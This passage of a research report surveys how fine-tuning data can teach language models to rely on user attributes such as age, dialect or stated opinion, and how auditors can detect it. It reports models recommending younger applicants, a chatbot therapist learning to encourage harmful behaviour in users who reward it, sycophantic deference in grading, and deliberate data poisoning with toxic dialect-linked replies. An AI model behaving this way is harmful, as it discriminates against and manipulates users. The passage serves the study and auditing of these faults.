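One training question is about how a breeding coordinator should match, defer or remove candidates whose records mention sex, kinship and seasonal readiness. The corresponding test question is about how a mentorship coordinator can keep records of gender, kinship and seasonal availability from leading to discrimination. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B suggested anonymised records and bias audits. After fine-tuning, it answered that sex or relatedness should change a person's eligibility only where it affects things like "reproductive status".

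The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates don't estimate how often the fault would appear in ordinary use. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above those of the base models. Scores on general alignment tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the fault. Dolly, an existing public dataset, contained a milder version of the problem. Bakman and colleagues selected 391 Dolly examples that ask the model to choose among options, such as foods for a keto diet. Fine-tuning on these produced more misaligned answers about group fairness than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples. When a question about fair hiring listed younger and older applicants, one model replied, "You should prioritise younger applicants."

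All these questions concern people described in the prompt, not the user, and the study measured how a habit spreads to a new context rather than a correlation between an attribute and a reply. But it still shows why reading the examples is not enough. The problem arose because the dataset had no questions about people, for whom choosing by sex is usually wrong. Adding 25 such questions with good answers removed the effect. A missing kind of example appears as an empty cell in a table, but a reviewer who reads one example at a time has no way to notice it.

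### Building the tables

The bank would start by listing the user attributes that should not determine the reply, and the cues that could reveal each one. For age, the cues include a mention of a pension, words such as "passbook", and an age stated in the user's messages, the system prompt or stored memories.

The next step is to label every record with the attribute, the cues, the ending of the reply and the task variable, which is whatever should determine the reply (here, complexity). The people who label complexity should not see the customer's age or the recorded reply. If they assume that a customer who was sent to an adviser must have asked something complex, the later tables will show no age bias even if the bank's staff were biased. Replies without fixed endings need another measurable feature, such as their length or whether they recommend a product.

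With the labels in place, the bank can cross-tabulate age and reply.

| | "See an adviser" | "Apply online" |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 60 or under | 500 | 4,500 |

The phi coefficient summarises a table like this in one number. It is 0 when the two variables are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each determines the other. If the cells are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, then

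*φ* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

For the bank this is (4,500² − 500²) / 5,000² = 0.8, a very strong association.

Phi can be small even when an attribute and an output are strongly associated, if the output is rare. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) used a collection of short biographies whose training set has 973 female and 173 male paralegals, and 8,105 female and 13,064 male attorneys. Women make up 85% of the paralegals and 38% of the attorneys, yet phi is only 0.21, because paralegals are about 5% of the total. The odds ratio, which divides the odds that a woman in the training set is a paralegal by the same odds for a man, does not shrink in this way and is about 9. An auditor should therefore look at the percentages and the odds ratio as well as phi.

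The bank then repeats its table separately for complex and simple questions.

| | "See an adviser" | "Apply online" |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, over 60 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Complex, 60 or under | 500 | 0 |
| Simple, over 60 | 0 | 500 |
| Simple, 60 or under | 0 | 4,500 |

The staff sent every customer with a complex question to an adviser and every customer with a simple one to the website, regardless of age. Age predicts the reply in the overall table, but the split table shows that the staff did not use age to decide it. If they had sent 200 of the 500 older customers with simple questions to an adviser, the split table would show 40% of them getting an adviser, compared with 0% of younger customers with simple questions. The bank would then have to correct the replies before training.

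Finally, the bank counts the conflict cases and finds 500 simple questions from older customers and 500 complex ones from younger customers. It should report the two counts separately, because a total of 1,000 could consist entirely of one kind. If either count is close to zero, the bank can collect more cases of that kind or rebalance the data.

Including many conflict cases, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, does not guarantee that a particular network will learn to get them right. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small networks to judge whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, with the largest number's own parity as the shortcut. When the shortcut matched the answer in 90% of training examples, 23 of 30 runs of a two-layer network at some point got every new conflict case right. When it matched in only 50%, none did. One-layer networks with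 a single attention head had no successes at 90% and 10 out of 30 at 50%. A shortcut that matches half the time carries no information, so the failures at 50% probably reflect how hard the sum's parity is to learn.

### Why a clean split table does not make the model safe

The split table uses a complexity column that the model never receives. The model has to infer complexity from the customer's words, and the toy model showed that training then rewards using the age cue, even when complexity explains every reply.

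Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this situation in a linear model. One input determined the answer perfectly, so split tables for these data would show no problem. A second input agreed with the answer 90% of the time and was ten times as large, which made it much easier to learn. After training on 1,000 examples, the model was right on about 90% of new ordinary cases but only about 30% of new conflict cases, because it had memorised the conflict cases in its training data, as in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues.

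Matton and colleagues found the same failure in language models. They fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training set, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, which left 100 conflict cases among 2,000 examples. The test set reversed these proportions. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than a random attorney, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.76 on average before fine-tuning. Afterwards they scored 0.38 when trained only on the answers and 0.27 when trained on the whole text. Models trained on balanced data scored about 0.94, so the biographies contained enough information to tell the jobs apart.

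Gender in this experiment is an attribute of the person described, but a companion experiment used a correlation between the user's stated opinion and the correct answer. The models graded maths solutions, and the user's message ended with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the training data, the user called 95% of the wrong solutions incorrect, but only 5% of the right ones. When tested with the pattern reversed, the fine-tuned models scored below 0.08. The models had scored only 0.11 before fine-tuning, so most of this deference to the user was already there. Training on balanced data raised the score to between 0.69 and 0.79.

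### Missing and mistaken labels

The bank knows its customers' ages, but most developers don't know who wrote the messages in their data. If ages are missing at random from 2,000 of the bank's records, the rest contain about 800 conflict cases, and the true total could be anywhere from 800 to 2,800. Missing ages are a bigger problem when they aren't missing at random. For example, if the bank takes ages only from the messages, and older customers rarely mention their age when they ask something simple, the records without ages will come mostly from older customers with simple questions. Those are conflict cases, so the labelled records will overstate the correlation.

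Random mistakes have the opposite effect, making the data look much safer than they are. If 20% of the age labels are wrong in both groups, phi falls from 0.8 to 0.48, and the number of apparent conflict cases rises from 1,000 to 2,600.

Some developers may want to use a language model to fill in the missing labels. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes language models as potentially powerful tools for this, but warns that estimated attributes can amplify biases already in the data. The warning is more persuasive given the results of Panda and colleagues, whose models readily guessed the gender and race of people asking neutral questions. If a model labels complex questions as coming from older people, it would create a correlation between age and reply in data that had none. Before relying on such labels, a developer should compare a sample of them with what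 users have reported about themselves.

An auditor also needs to know how much a result varies for reasons other than missing labels. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census data to run audits that recommend one of several ways to make a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%, partly because each rerun also drew different data. A result can therefore change for reasons other than missing labels, and the bank could check how much its own table varies by recomputing it on several random samples. The experiment doesn't show that a table with missing labels is accurate, because Tomar used the full labels to measure the outcomes.

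Labelling users also creates a privacy risk. A company that guesses every customer's ethnicity to check its data ends up with a list of ethnicities, some of them wrong, that somebody could leak or reuse. Labelling only a sample reduces the risk. With 1,000 random records, the bank could estimate the 90% figure for older customers to within about three percentage points, then keep the counts and delete the labels. Instead of labelling people, it could also count how often cues such as "passbook" appear with "see an adviser". This requires no guess about anyone's age, and the model will be trained on the words themselves, but it is hard to know which words to count.

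### Searching for cues with UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search when the model is a text classifier, which assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples with the labels removed and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For the bank, one line might test whether the message contains "passbook". A second language model checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and the program merges near-duplicates.

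The program then runs every test on the training sample and keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label. Each association must appear in two separate parts of the data, with a correction for the number of patterns tested, because some of several hundred patterns would pass by chance. These steps can happen before fine-tuning.

The remaining steps need a trained classifier. UNMASK first checks whether the classifier still favours the associated label on conflict cases. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, for instance by changing "my passbook account" to "my savings account". The code checks that the pattern is gone, and the second model checks that the right answer is unchanged. UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses if the probability of the associated label drops by more than three percentage points on average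 and the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced 625 candidates and kept ten. The causal check confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models. Removing the words that the two sentences shared had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "follows" by 15 points.

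The pattern with the strongest association in the data has "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the check on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. They are right in general, but this example is weak evidence. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points for a negation pattern that passed, and the 27 usable pairs were too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

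On film reviews, the check rejected all 13 patterns it could test. This was the desired result, because most were words such as "terrible" or "excellent", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. On online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, all ten patterns passed. Six contained names of social groups, and together these covered all eight identities that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female". The identities describe people mentioned in the comments, not users. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern. When the researchers used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's final layer on them, the lowest accuracy of any group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result with hand-labelled groups.

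The language-model calls for the MNLI run cost less than $10, so the method is affordable. Its main limits are in what it can express. Tone, topic and most features of dialect cannot be written as a true-or-false test on the wording, although they can be strong cues to who the user is. Some of these cues are found only after training, when a method such as TURF traces a model's failure back to the training data. The causal check also needs a label whose probability it can measure. The bank's assistant has one in its two endings, but a chatbot that gives open-ended career advice does not. For such systems, only the search can be used. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, and found that length and formatting often went with rejection in one part of the collection. They had no model to test, so they could not check whether a model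 had learned to rely on these features.

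## Experiments that plant a known correlation

Checking the training data can't show the bank whether its fine-tuned model will rely on age, or whether its later tests would detect it. If those tests find nothing, the model may not rely on age, or the tests may be too weak to show that it does.

Planting a correlation helps with both problems. A tester adds a correlation of known strength to training data, fine-tunes a model on that data and measures what the model learned. Repeating this at several strengths shows how strong a correlation has to be before a model relies on it. The tester can then run the bank's usual tests on the models that learned the correlation, to see whether those tests detect a fault known to be there.

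### Designing the experiment

The tester starts with an attribute and an output that the base model doesn't already connect, so any link that appears later must come from training. The bank might use whether the customer mentions owning a dog as the attribute and keep its two endings as the output. Many experiments instead use features unrelated to the user. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) ties mentions of ambiance to positive restaurant reviews.

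The tester could keep every reply correct and have dog owners ask most of the complex questions. A model can then fit the data perfectly without using dog ownership, just as it could fit the bank's own records without using age. Alternatively, the tester could change the replies so that dog owners with simple questions are also told to "see an adviser". The model then has to use dog ownership to fit the data, so its doing so is weak evidence that it would also pick up a coincidental correlation.

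If the two endings are equally common, the tester might train models on datasets in which dog ownership correctly predicts the ending 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% of the time. The datasets would all have the same number of records, share of dog owners and share of complex questions. The models trained at 50%, where there is no correlation, are the control. Fine-tuning can change how a model treats dog owners even if the data contain no correlation, and without a control the tester would wrongly attribute that change to the planted correlation.

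Each correlation strength needs several training runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. The experiments with competing text features showed that a single run can be misleading.

The tester then evaluates every model on new questions, including a balanced set, in which the dog is unrelated to the right ending, and a reversed set, in which it always points to the wrong one. Suppose a model decides by the dog on a share *m* of the questions, chosen at random, and correctly by complexity on the rest. If the dog points to the right ending in a share *a* of the test questions, then

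accuracy = 1 − *m*(1 − *a*).

A model that bases its answer on the dog for a fifth of the questions gets 98% right on data with the 90% correlation it was trained on, 90% on the balanced set and 80% on the reversed set. On data like the training data, the fault lowers accuracy by only two points and would be easy to overlook.

Even a perfect correlation in the data may not produce the intended model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low-intensity medication. The attributes belong to the patient in a medical exam question, not to the user. Each training set had 1,500 questions with the attribute, all with the biased answer, and 500 without it, all with the medically correct answer.

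To count as a success for the age bias, a model had to choose the aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of the others. The untrained model did so for 30% and 23%. Across the three biases, only 163 of 603 candidate models met the thresholds. Some of the rest had learned the bias too weakly, and others applied it to everyone. The low rate is partly by design, because 315 of the candidates were blends of a biased model with the original one. Even without the blends, only 105 of 288 passed. Without this check, a tester might blame an audit for missing a bias the model never had.

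### Surnames that predict facts

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of a planted correlation and kept the rest of the design fixed. They invented 20,000 people and gave each six facts: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. They trained the models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, using 50 different text templates for each person, and then trained them to answer questions about 5,000 of those 10,000.

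The researchers assigned certain facts to surnames, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability *ρ*, a person's fact followed the surname, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random from all the possible values. If there are *k* possible values, the fact matches the surname with probability

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*.

With two values and *ρ* = 0.8, this gives a match rate of 90%, as in the bank example. With many values, the match rate is close to *ρ*. Every fact was true of its invented person, so a model could get everything right by memorising individuals and ignoring surnames.

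The researchers tested whether standard methods can tell when a model is making something up. They took 2,000 people the models had read about and changed their middle names to create similarly named people the models had not. They asked the models where people in both groups were born, then ran several detectors on the answers. Most detectors measure the model's confidence, for instance by the probability it gives to its own words. Another, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to recognise false answers from the model's internal activity. Some detectors worked well at *ρ* = 0, but performance fell sharply as *ρ* rose, and most were poor at 0.9. The same happened in small models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on the invented people.

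When *ρ* is high, a model's confidence no longer reliably shows whether it has memorized a person's birth city. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. At *ρ* = 0, the model has no basis for giving any city more than about 1% for a person absent from its training data, whereas it can be nearly certain about someone it has memorized. At *ρ* = 0.9, the surname alone justifies giving one city about 90%, so high confidence can come from either memory or the surname. That confidence is well calibrated, since the guess would be right nine times in ten for new people from the same population, even though the model has learned nothing about them individually.

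Wang, Dong and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified learner that fits its training data exactly and also predicts well on new data. When a shortcut predicts the label 99% of the time, the learner becomes confident about new cases too, so a fixed confidence threshold can't pick them out. A learner that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless on new cases. The proof covers confidence but not probes. The probes plausibly failed because the surname triggers much the same internal activity as a remembered fact, which would leave them little to separate.

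The researchers also tried to teach the models to admit ignorance by adding fine-tuning examples that answered questions about strangers with "I don't know". As *ρ* rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had read about, and nearly all of this loss came from saying "I don't know" too often, not from wrong answers. Models that had trouble telling known people from strangers would make both errors. The pattern held for models from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

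The surname belongs to the person the question is about, not to the user. A smaller experiment in the same study used something closer to a user's cue, the wording of the question. During fine-tuning, it tied this wording to the fact the question asked for, such as a profession. Detection got worse as the link became stronger, and one confidence measure that had been almost perfect dropped sharply. When the researchers tied the wording to questions about strangers in the refusal training, both refusals and correct answers declined. Real users phrase questions differently, so a model could learn such a link from a group's habits. The wordings in this experiment, however, came from templates and did not represent any group.

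Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs in larger models, where nobody controlled the correlation. Wang, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-5 and three other models factual questions and used Wikipedia to measure how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear together. The models were more confident when these things often appeared together, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, a model answered that the Association for Computing Machinery had elected a certain computer scientist in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which appears with the phrase "computer scientist" far less often.

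An assistant's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it relies on a bank customer's age. The assistant may recommend an adviser with high confidence because the question is complex or because the customer is old.

### Three ways to fine-tune

The training method could also affect how readily a model picks up a correlation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the method in the bank's example: it makes the recorded reply more probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻), and minimises

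−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))]).

Here *π* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, *π*₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and *β* is a constant that sets the scale. This is the earlier formula for preferences with the reward *r* replaced by *β* log(*π*/*π*₀), so DPO needs no separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs, so Williams and colleagues could use it with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

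In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built nine training sets, each with its own planted pattern, and made the pattern present in either 10% or 90% of the examples, which gave 162 trained models. The patterns were text features such as words, dates and answer ranges, and were unrelated to the user. In one set, preferred answers contained a date and rejected ones did not, although the date had nothing to do with whether the answer was correct. The table gives average accuracy on broader test questions for six of the nine sets.

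| Planted pattern | SFT: 10% / 90% | DPO: 10% / 90% | KTO: 10% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers contain certain words | 55.1% / 56.7% | 77.5% / 78.1% | 80.2% / 80.7% |
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% / 64.3% | 78.7% / 77.9% | 80.0% / 75.1% |
| Reading: right answers contain certain words | 46.6% / 46.9% | 30.5% / 30.7% | 31.1% / 30.6% |
| Reading: right answers contain a date | 39.9% / 42.3% | 31.1% / 30.2% | 30.4% / 31.7% |
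| Reading: answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% / 32.0% | 30.5% / 30.1% | 30.2% / 29.0% |
| Reading: preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5% / 10.8% | 30.9% / 28.4% | 30.7% / 20.0% |

The other three sets tested instructions such as ending every sentence with a given word. SFT and KTO scored below 1% at both levels on two of these, so those two sets are of little use for comparing strengths.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO do better in maths and SFT does better in reading. This describes the levels of accuracy, but the changes in accuracy between 10% and 90% look different. SFT had the largest losses in reading and gained more than ten points on one of the maths sets. Most of the other changes are small. The largest drop comes from training on replies that mostly say "no answer", and a model that copies such data will naturally answer few questions.

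Three features of the design limit the conclusions these numbers support. There is no 0% condition, so the effect of the first 10% is unknown. Accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance, because a model could add a pointless date to every answer and still be right. Counting the pointless dates would have been more informative. The SFT runs went over the data three times instead of once, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. DPO and KTO may have been stable only because they changed the models less.

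The clinical experiment supports this explanation. When Wang, Bau and Wallace used plain DPO with low learning rates, the models did not learn the age and race biases. With higher rates, many of the models' replies became unusable. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply, as SFT does, solved both problems. With that term, 34 of 72 DPO models passed the thresholds, compared with 24 of 72 SFT models. So DPO can plant a bias at least as reliably as SFT, given suitable settings.

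The comparison may also not carry over to user attributes because most of the features that Shuieh and colleagues planted were in the replies. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred reply from the rejected one, so it directly rewards a planted feature such as a date. A user's age is in the prompt, which both replies share, so the model has to learn that age changes which reply is preferred. These two problems may differ in difficulty, and the experiment tested only the first.

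### One token, and the rank of an adapter

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes far fewer computing resources than changing all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, *BA*. *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which training can change *W*.

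In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) tested whether this limit protects a model from shortcuts. He inserted irrelevant dates, country names or pieces of web-page code into texts of one class, such as positive film reviews, and used LoRA to fine-tune models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters as classifiers. He varied the share of the class's texts that received insertions from 0% to 100%, and the amount inserted from a single token (a word or piece of a word) to 10% of a text's length.

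A single token can determine nearly all of a classifier's predictions. In a test with 25,000 texts in two classes, a model fine-tuned without the token, a date, put 14,003 texts in class 0. When every class 0 training text contained a date, adding a date to all the test texts made the model put 24,686 in class 0. When the dates were in the class 1 training texts instead, the model put 24,488 in class 1. About half the test texts belonged to the other class, and in nearly all of these conflict cases the model followed the date. The correlation was extreme, however. Every training text of one class contained a date and the experimenter added none to the other class, whereas the bank's age rule has 1,000 exceptions.

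The effect of rank depended on the number of inserted tokens. With a single token per text, raising the rank widened the gap between accuracy on test texts with the matching token and accuracy on clean ones, particularly when at least half the class's training texts contained the token. When half of the class's training texts had inserted tokens amounting to 10% of the text, raising the rank usually narrowed the gap. For the smallest model on film reviews, the gap fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

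Mateos Salles explains this by the number of directions each feature needs. A repeated token shifts the model's internal activity in a single direction, which even rank 1 can represent, while judging a review takes several directions. Extra rank therefore helps the model learn the real task, if learning it still improves the model's fit to the training data. He says this explanation fits the results but does not claim to have proved it.

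The evidence for greater robustness at high rank is mixed. On a set of common-sense questions, the smallest model's gap barely changed (9.5 points at rank 1 and 10.0 at rank 64), and the gap for one model with 3 billion parameters grew from 4.6 to 8.8. The gap is also an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on the token. If a model always gets texts with the matching token right, the gap equals its error rate on clean texts. A higher rank could then close the gap by making the model better at the task, even if its answers still followed the token whenever the token and the text pointed to different answers. Testing on reversed data would distinguish better task performance from less reliance on the token. Developers can't rely on either a high or a low rank as a safeguard.

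### Dialect as the planted cue

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine used dialect as the planted feature in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). Unlike an inserted date, which is an artificial cue, dialect is a user attribute and runs through the whole message. The researchers had GPT-4o write prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with toxic, stereotyped replies. They mixed these into an ordinary instruction dataset, a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately adding harmful examples to a training set. They then fine-tuned small models with LoRA and compared the replies to AAVE prompts with the replies to the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE).

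The table shows the average toxicity of the replies from two Llama models, as scored by a classifier called Detoxify. Higher scores are worse.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | 1B model: AAVE / SAE | 3B model: AAVE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |
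| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |

With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000, both models became much more toxic towards AAVE prompts than towards SAE prompts. This is good evidence that a few hundred examples can make a model's behaviour depend on dialect. The smaller model also became more toxic towards SAE prompts, with its score rising from 0.3 to 11.5. The poisoning therefore caused both a global shift and a shift that depends on the user.

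The results don't support a simple relation between the amount of poison and the effect. When the same 200 poisoned examples were diluted among 15,000 ordinary ones, they had a larger effect on the smaller model but almost none on the larger one. Abbas and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, but the 3B model had the higher AAVE score in only three of the six poisoned conditions. Of the other models tested, Mistral 7B became steadily more toxic towards AAVE prompts within each dataset size as the poisoning rate rose. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score hardly changed until the last condition, partly because the model sometimes replied in Chinese, which lowered the score. With a single figure for each condition and no repeated seeds, nobody can tell how much of this unevenness is due to chance.

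A second measure shows why a baseline with no poisoned examples matters. GPT-4o judged whether replies to AAVE prompts reflected any of ten stereotypes. It flagged 34% of Qwen's replies when the training data had four poisoned examples, and 42% when it had 200 among about 4,000. The researchers give no figure for Qwen without poisoned examples, so most of the 34% may predate the poisoning or may reflect how GPT-4o interprets AAVE prompts.

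The planted replies were harmful, so the models had to use some feature of the poisoned prompts to fit those replies. Ordinary fine-tuning data would more often contain a subtler correlation, such as shorter or less detailed replies to people who write in a dialect. The experiment doesn't show how readily a model would learn a correlation like that.

### Planting a correlation with the user

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to plant a correlation with an attribute of the user. Besides the dialect study, one example is the maths-grading experiment by Matton and colleagues, in which the user's stated opinion correlated with the right answer. *BadLingual* (2025) ties a planted behaviour to the language the user writes in. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses the user's stated role. The model expresses left-leaning policy views only if the user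 both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A tester who changed the user's employer but asked only about other subjects would miss this behaviour.

The cleanest example is an older experiment by Williams and colleagues, a follow-up to their work on a chatbot therapist. The only difference between the two kinds of user in the chatbot's stored memory was whether they liked red or blue. Users who liked red rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and users who liked blue did not. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the memory described such users as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Colour has no bearing on good therapy, so the result shows that a model can rely on an attribute that has no sensible connection to its reply.

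They also removed the memory and made the opening messages of the two groups identical, so the model could learn about a user only from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded such behaviour and in 20% of conversations with other users. An audit that uses only single messages would miss reliance on anything users reveal later in the conversation.

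In these follow-ups, half the simulated users gave the harmful kind of feedback, and favourite colour predicted the feedback perfectly. The results therefore can't show how weak the correlation could be before the model stopped using it. None of these studies takes a user attribute such as age and increases the strength of its correlation in steps from zero, with several seeds at each step. For the bank's problem, the best estimates still come from features that are not user attributes.

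### Checking whether a test finds the fault

Once a model has learned a planted correlation, a tester can try an auditing method on it. Wang, Bau and Wallace audited the 163 clinical models that had learned their planted correlations, using a method similar to that of AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. An auditing model, Gemma 4 31B, received ten biased answers from each clinical model, sent it questions for up to 15 turns and then wrote a description of the suspected bias. Another model scored from 1 to 5 how well the description matched the planted correlation.

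The auditor found the race bias most easily, then the gender bias, and did worst on age, even though all the models had passed the thresholds for their bias. It did better with models that mentioned the patient's attribute more often when explaining their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.79. An auditor that depends on such explanations will do badly with a model that uses an attribute without mentioning it. An extra tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the auditor's score on the age bias by 0.21.

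The method used to plant the bias can also affect an audit's result. The SFT models with the age bias kept about 74% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, compared with about 88% for the DPO models. Among the models with the race bias, the more accurate ones mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning. An audit may therefore succeed at a different rate on models damaged by the training than on a competent model that picked up the same bias by accident.

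The size of the planted effect also matters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which examines how models rank applicants, checked its method with a planted disparity of 0.5 and recovered 0.48. This is strong evidence that the method can measure a disparity of that size, but not that it would detect one a tenth as large. The bank should try its tests on models whose answers depend on the dog for, say, 50%, 10% and 2% of questions. If the tests miss the effect at 2%, then finding no effect of age would not rule out that the assistant relies on age for one customer in fifty.

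## Asking the same question with a different user attribute

The bank can test whether its fine-tuned assistant relies on age by asking it the same question twice, once as an older customer and once as a younger one, and comparing the replies. This swap test requires no access to the training data or the model's weights, so an outside auditor can run it too.

### Setting up the test

The bank starts by choosing questions whose right answer is the same at any age, such as how to replace a lost card, but not when to draw a pension. Someone who knows the subject should check the questions. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, a doctor reviewed every medical symptom to confirm that the right advice did not depend on the user's demographics. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues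 (2026) used salary questions that state the job, employer, location, education and experience, which leaves little legitimate reason for the answer to vary by race or gender. Even a checked list can contain mistakes. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reused questions from the doctor's list and noted that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are symptoms of a heart attack for many women.

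The list should also include borderline questions, because age affected the toy model's endings mainly on those. For each model, *Language Models Change Facts* kept the versions of its medical and legal questions that the model was least certain about. Selecting uncertain questions makes a small effect easier to detect, but the results overstate how often a user's identity matters for ordinary questions.

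Each question needs two versions that differ only in the attribute, such as "I am 68" and "I am 31". Comparing "I am 68" with a message that gives no age would mix the effect of being 68 with the effect of mentioning any personal detail. That second effect can be large. When Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge disputes from an online forum, adding a cue about the user's identity lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points, whichever group the cue indicated. A third version with no age is still useful for showing which of the two users gets the unusual treatment.

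Next, the bank fixes the sampling settings. A chatbot chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable option, which makes a test easy to reproduce but can hide an effect. If being 68 raises the probability of "see an adviser" from 10% to 40%, the assistant still recommends the website to both customers at temperature 0, but at a normal temperature it sends the 68-year-old to an adviser noticeably more often. The bank should therefore use the same temperature, system prompt and length limit as the real product, and start a new conversation for every question.

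At a normal temperature, one pair of replies can differ by chance, so the bank asks each version several times. Weeber and colleagues sampled three replies to every prompt at temperature 1. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities needs fewer repeats. *Language Models Change Facts* used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which reveal small shifts without any sampling.

### Counting the answers that change

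Suppose the bank asks 400 questions, each once as a 68-year-old and once as a 31-year-old, and gets these results.

| | 31-year-old: "see an adviser" | 31-year-old: "apply online" |
|---|---|---|
| 68-year-old: "see an adviser" | 170 | 70 |
| 68-year-old: "apply online" | 10 | 150 |

On 70 of the 400 questions, the assistant sends only the older customer to an adviser, and on 10 it sends only the younger one. The flip rate is the share of paired requests on which the answer changes, which here is (70 + 10)/400 = 20%. The directional effect is the shift towards one answer after opposite flips cancel, which here is (70 − 10)/400, or 15 percentage points towards an adviser for the older customer.

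The bank could also find the 15-point difference by comparing averages, since the assistant sends the older customer to an adviser on 60% of the questions and the younger one on 45%. But these averages do not determine the flip rate, which could be anywhere from 15% (60 questions, all flipping in one direction) to 95% (380 questions, 220 flipping one way and 160 the other). The bank has to keep each pair of replies together to measure it. Assistant C from the earlier example, which used age in opposite directions for loans and savings, would have a flip rate of 100% and a directional effect of zero.

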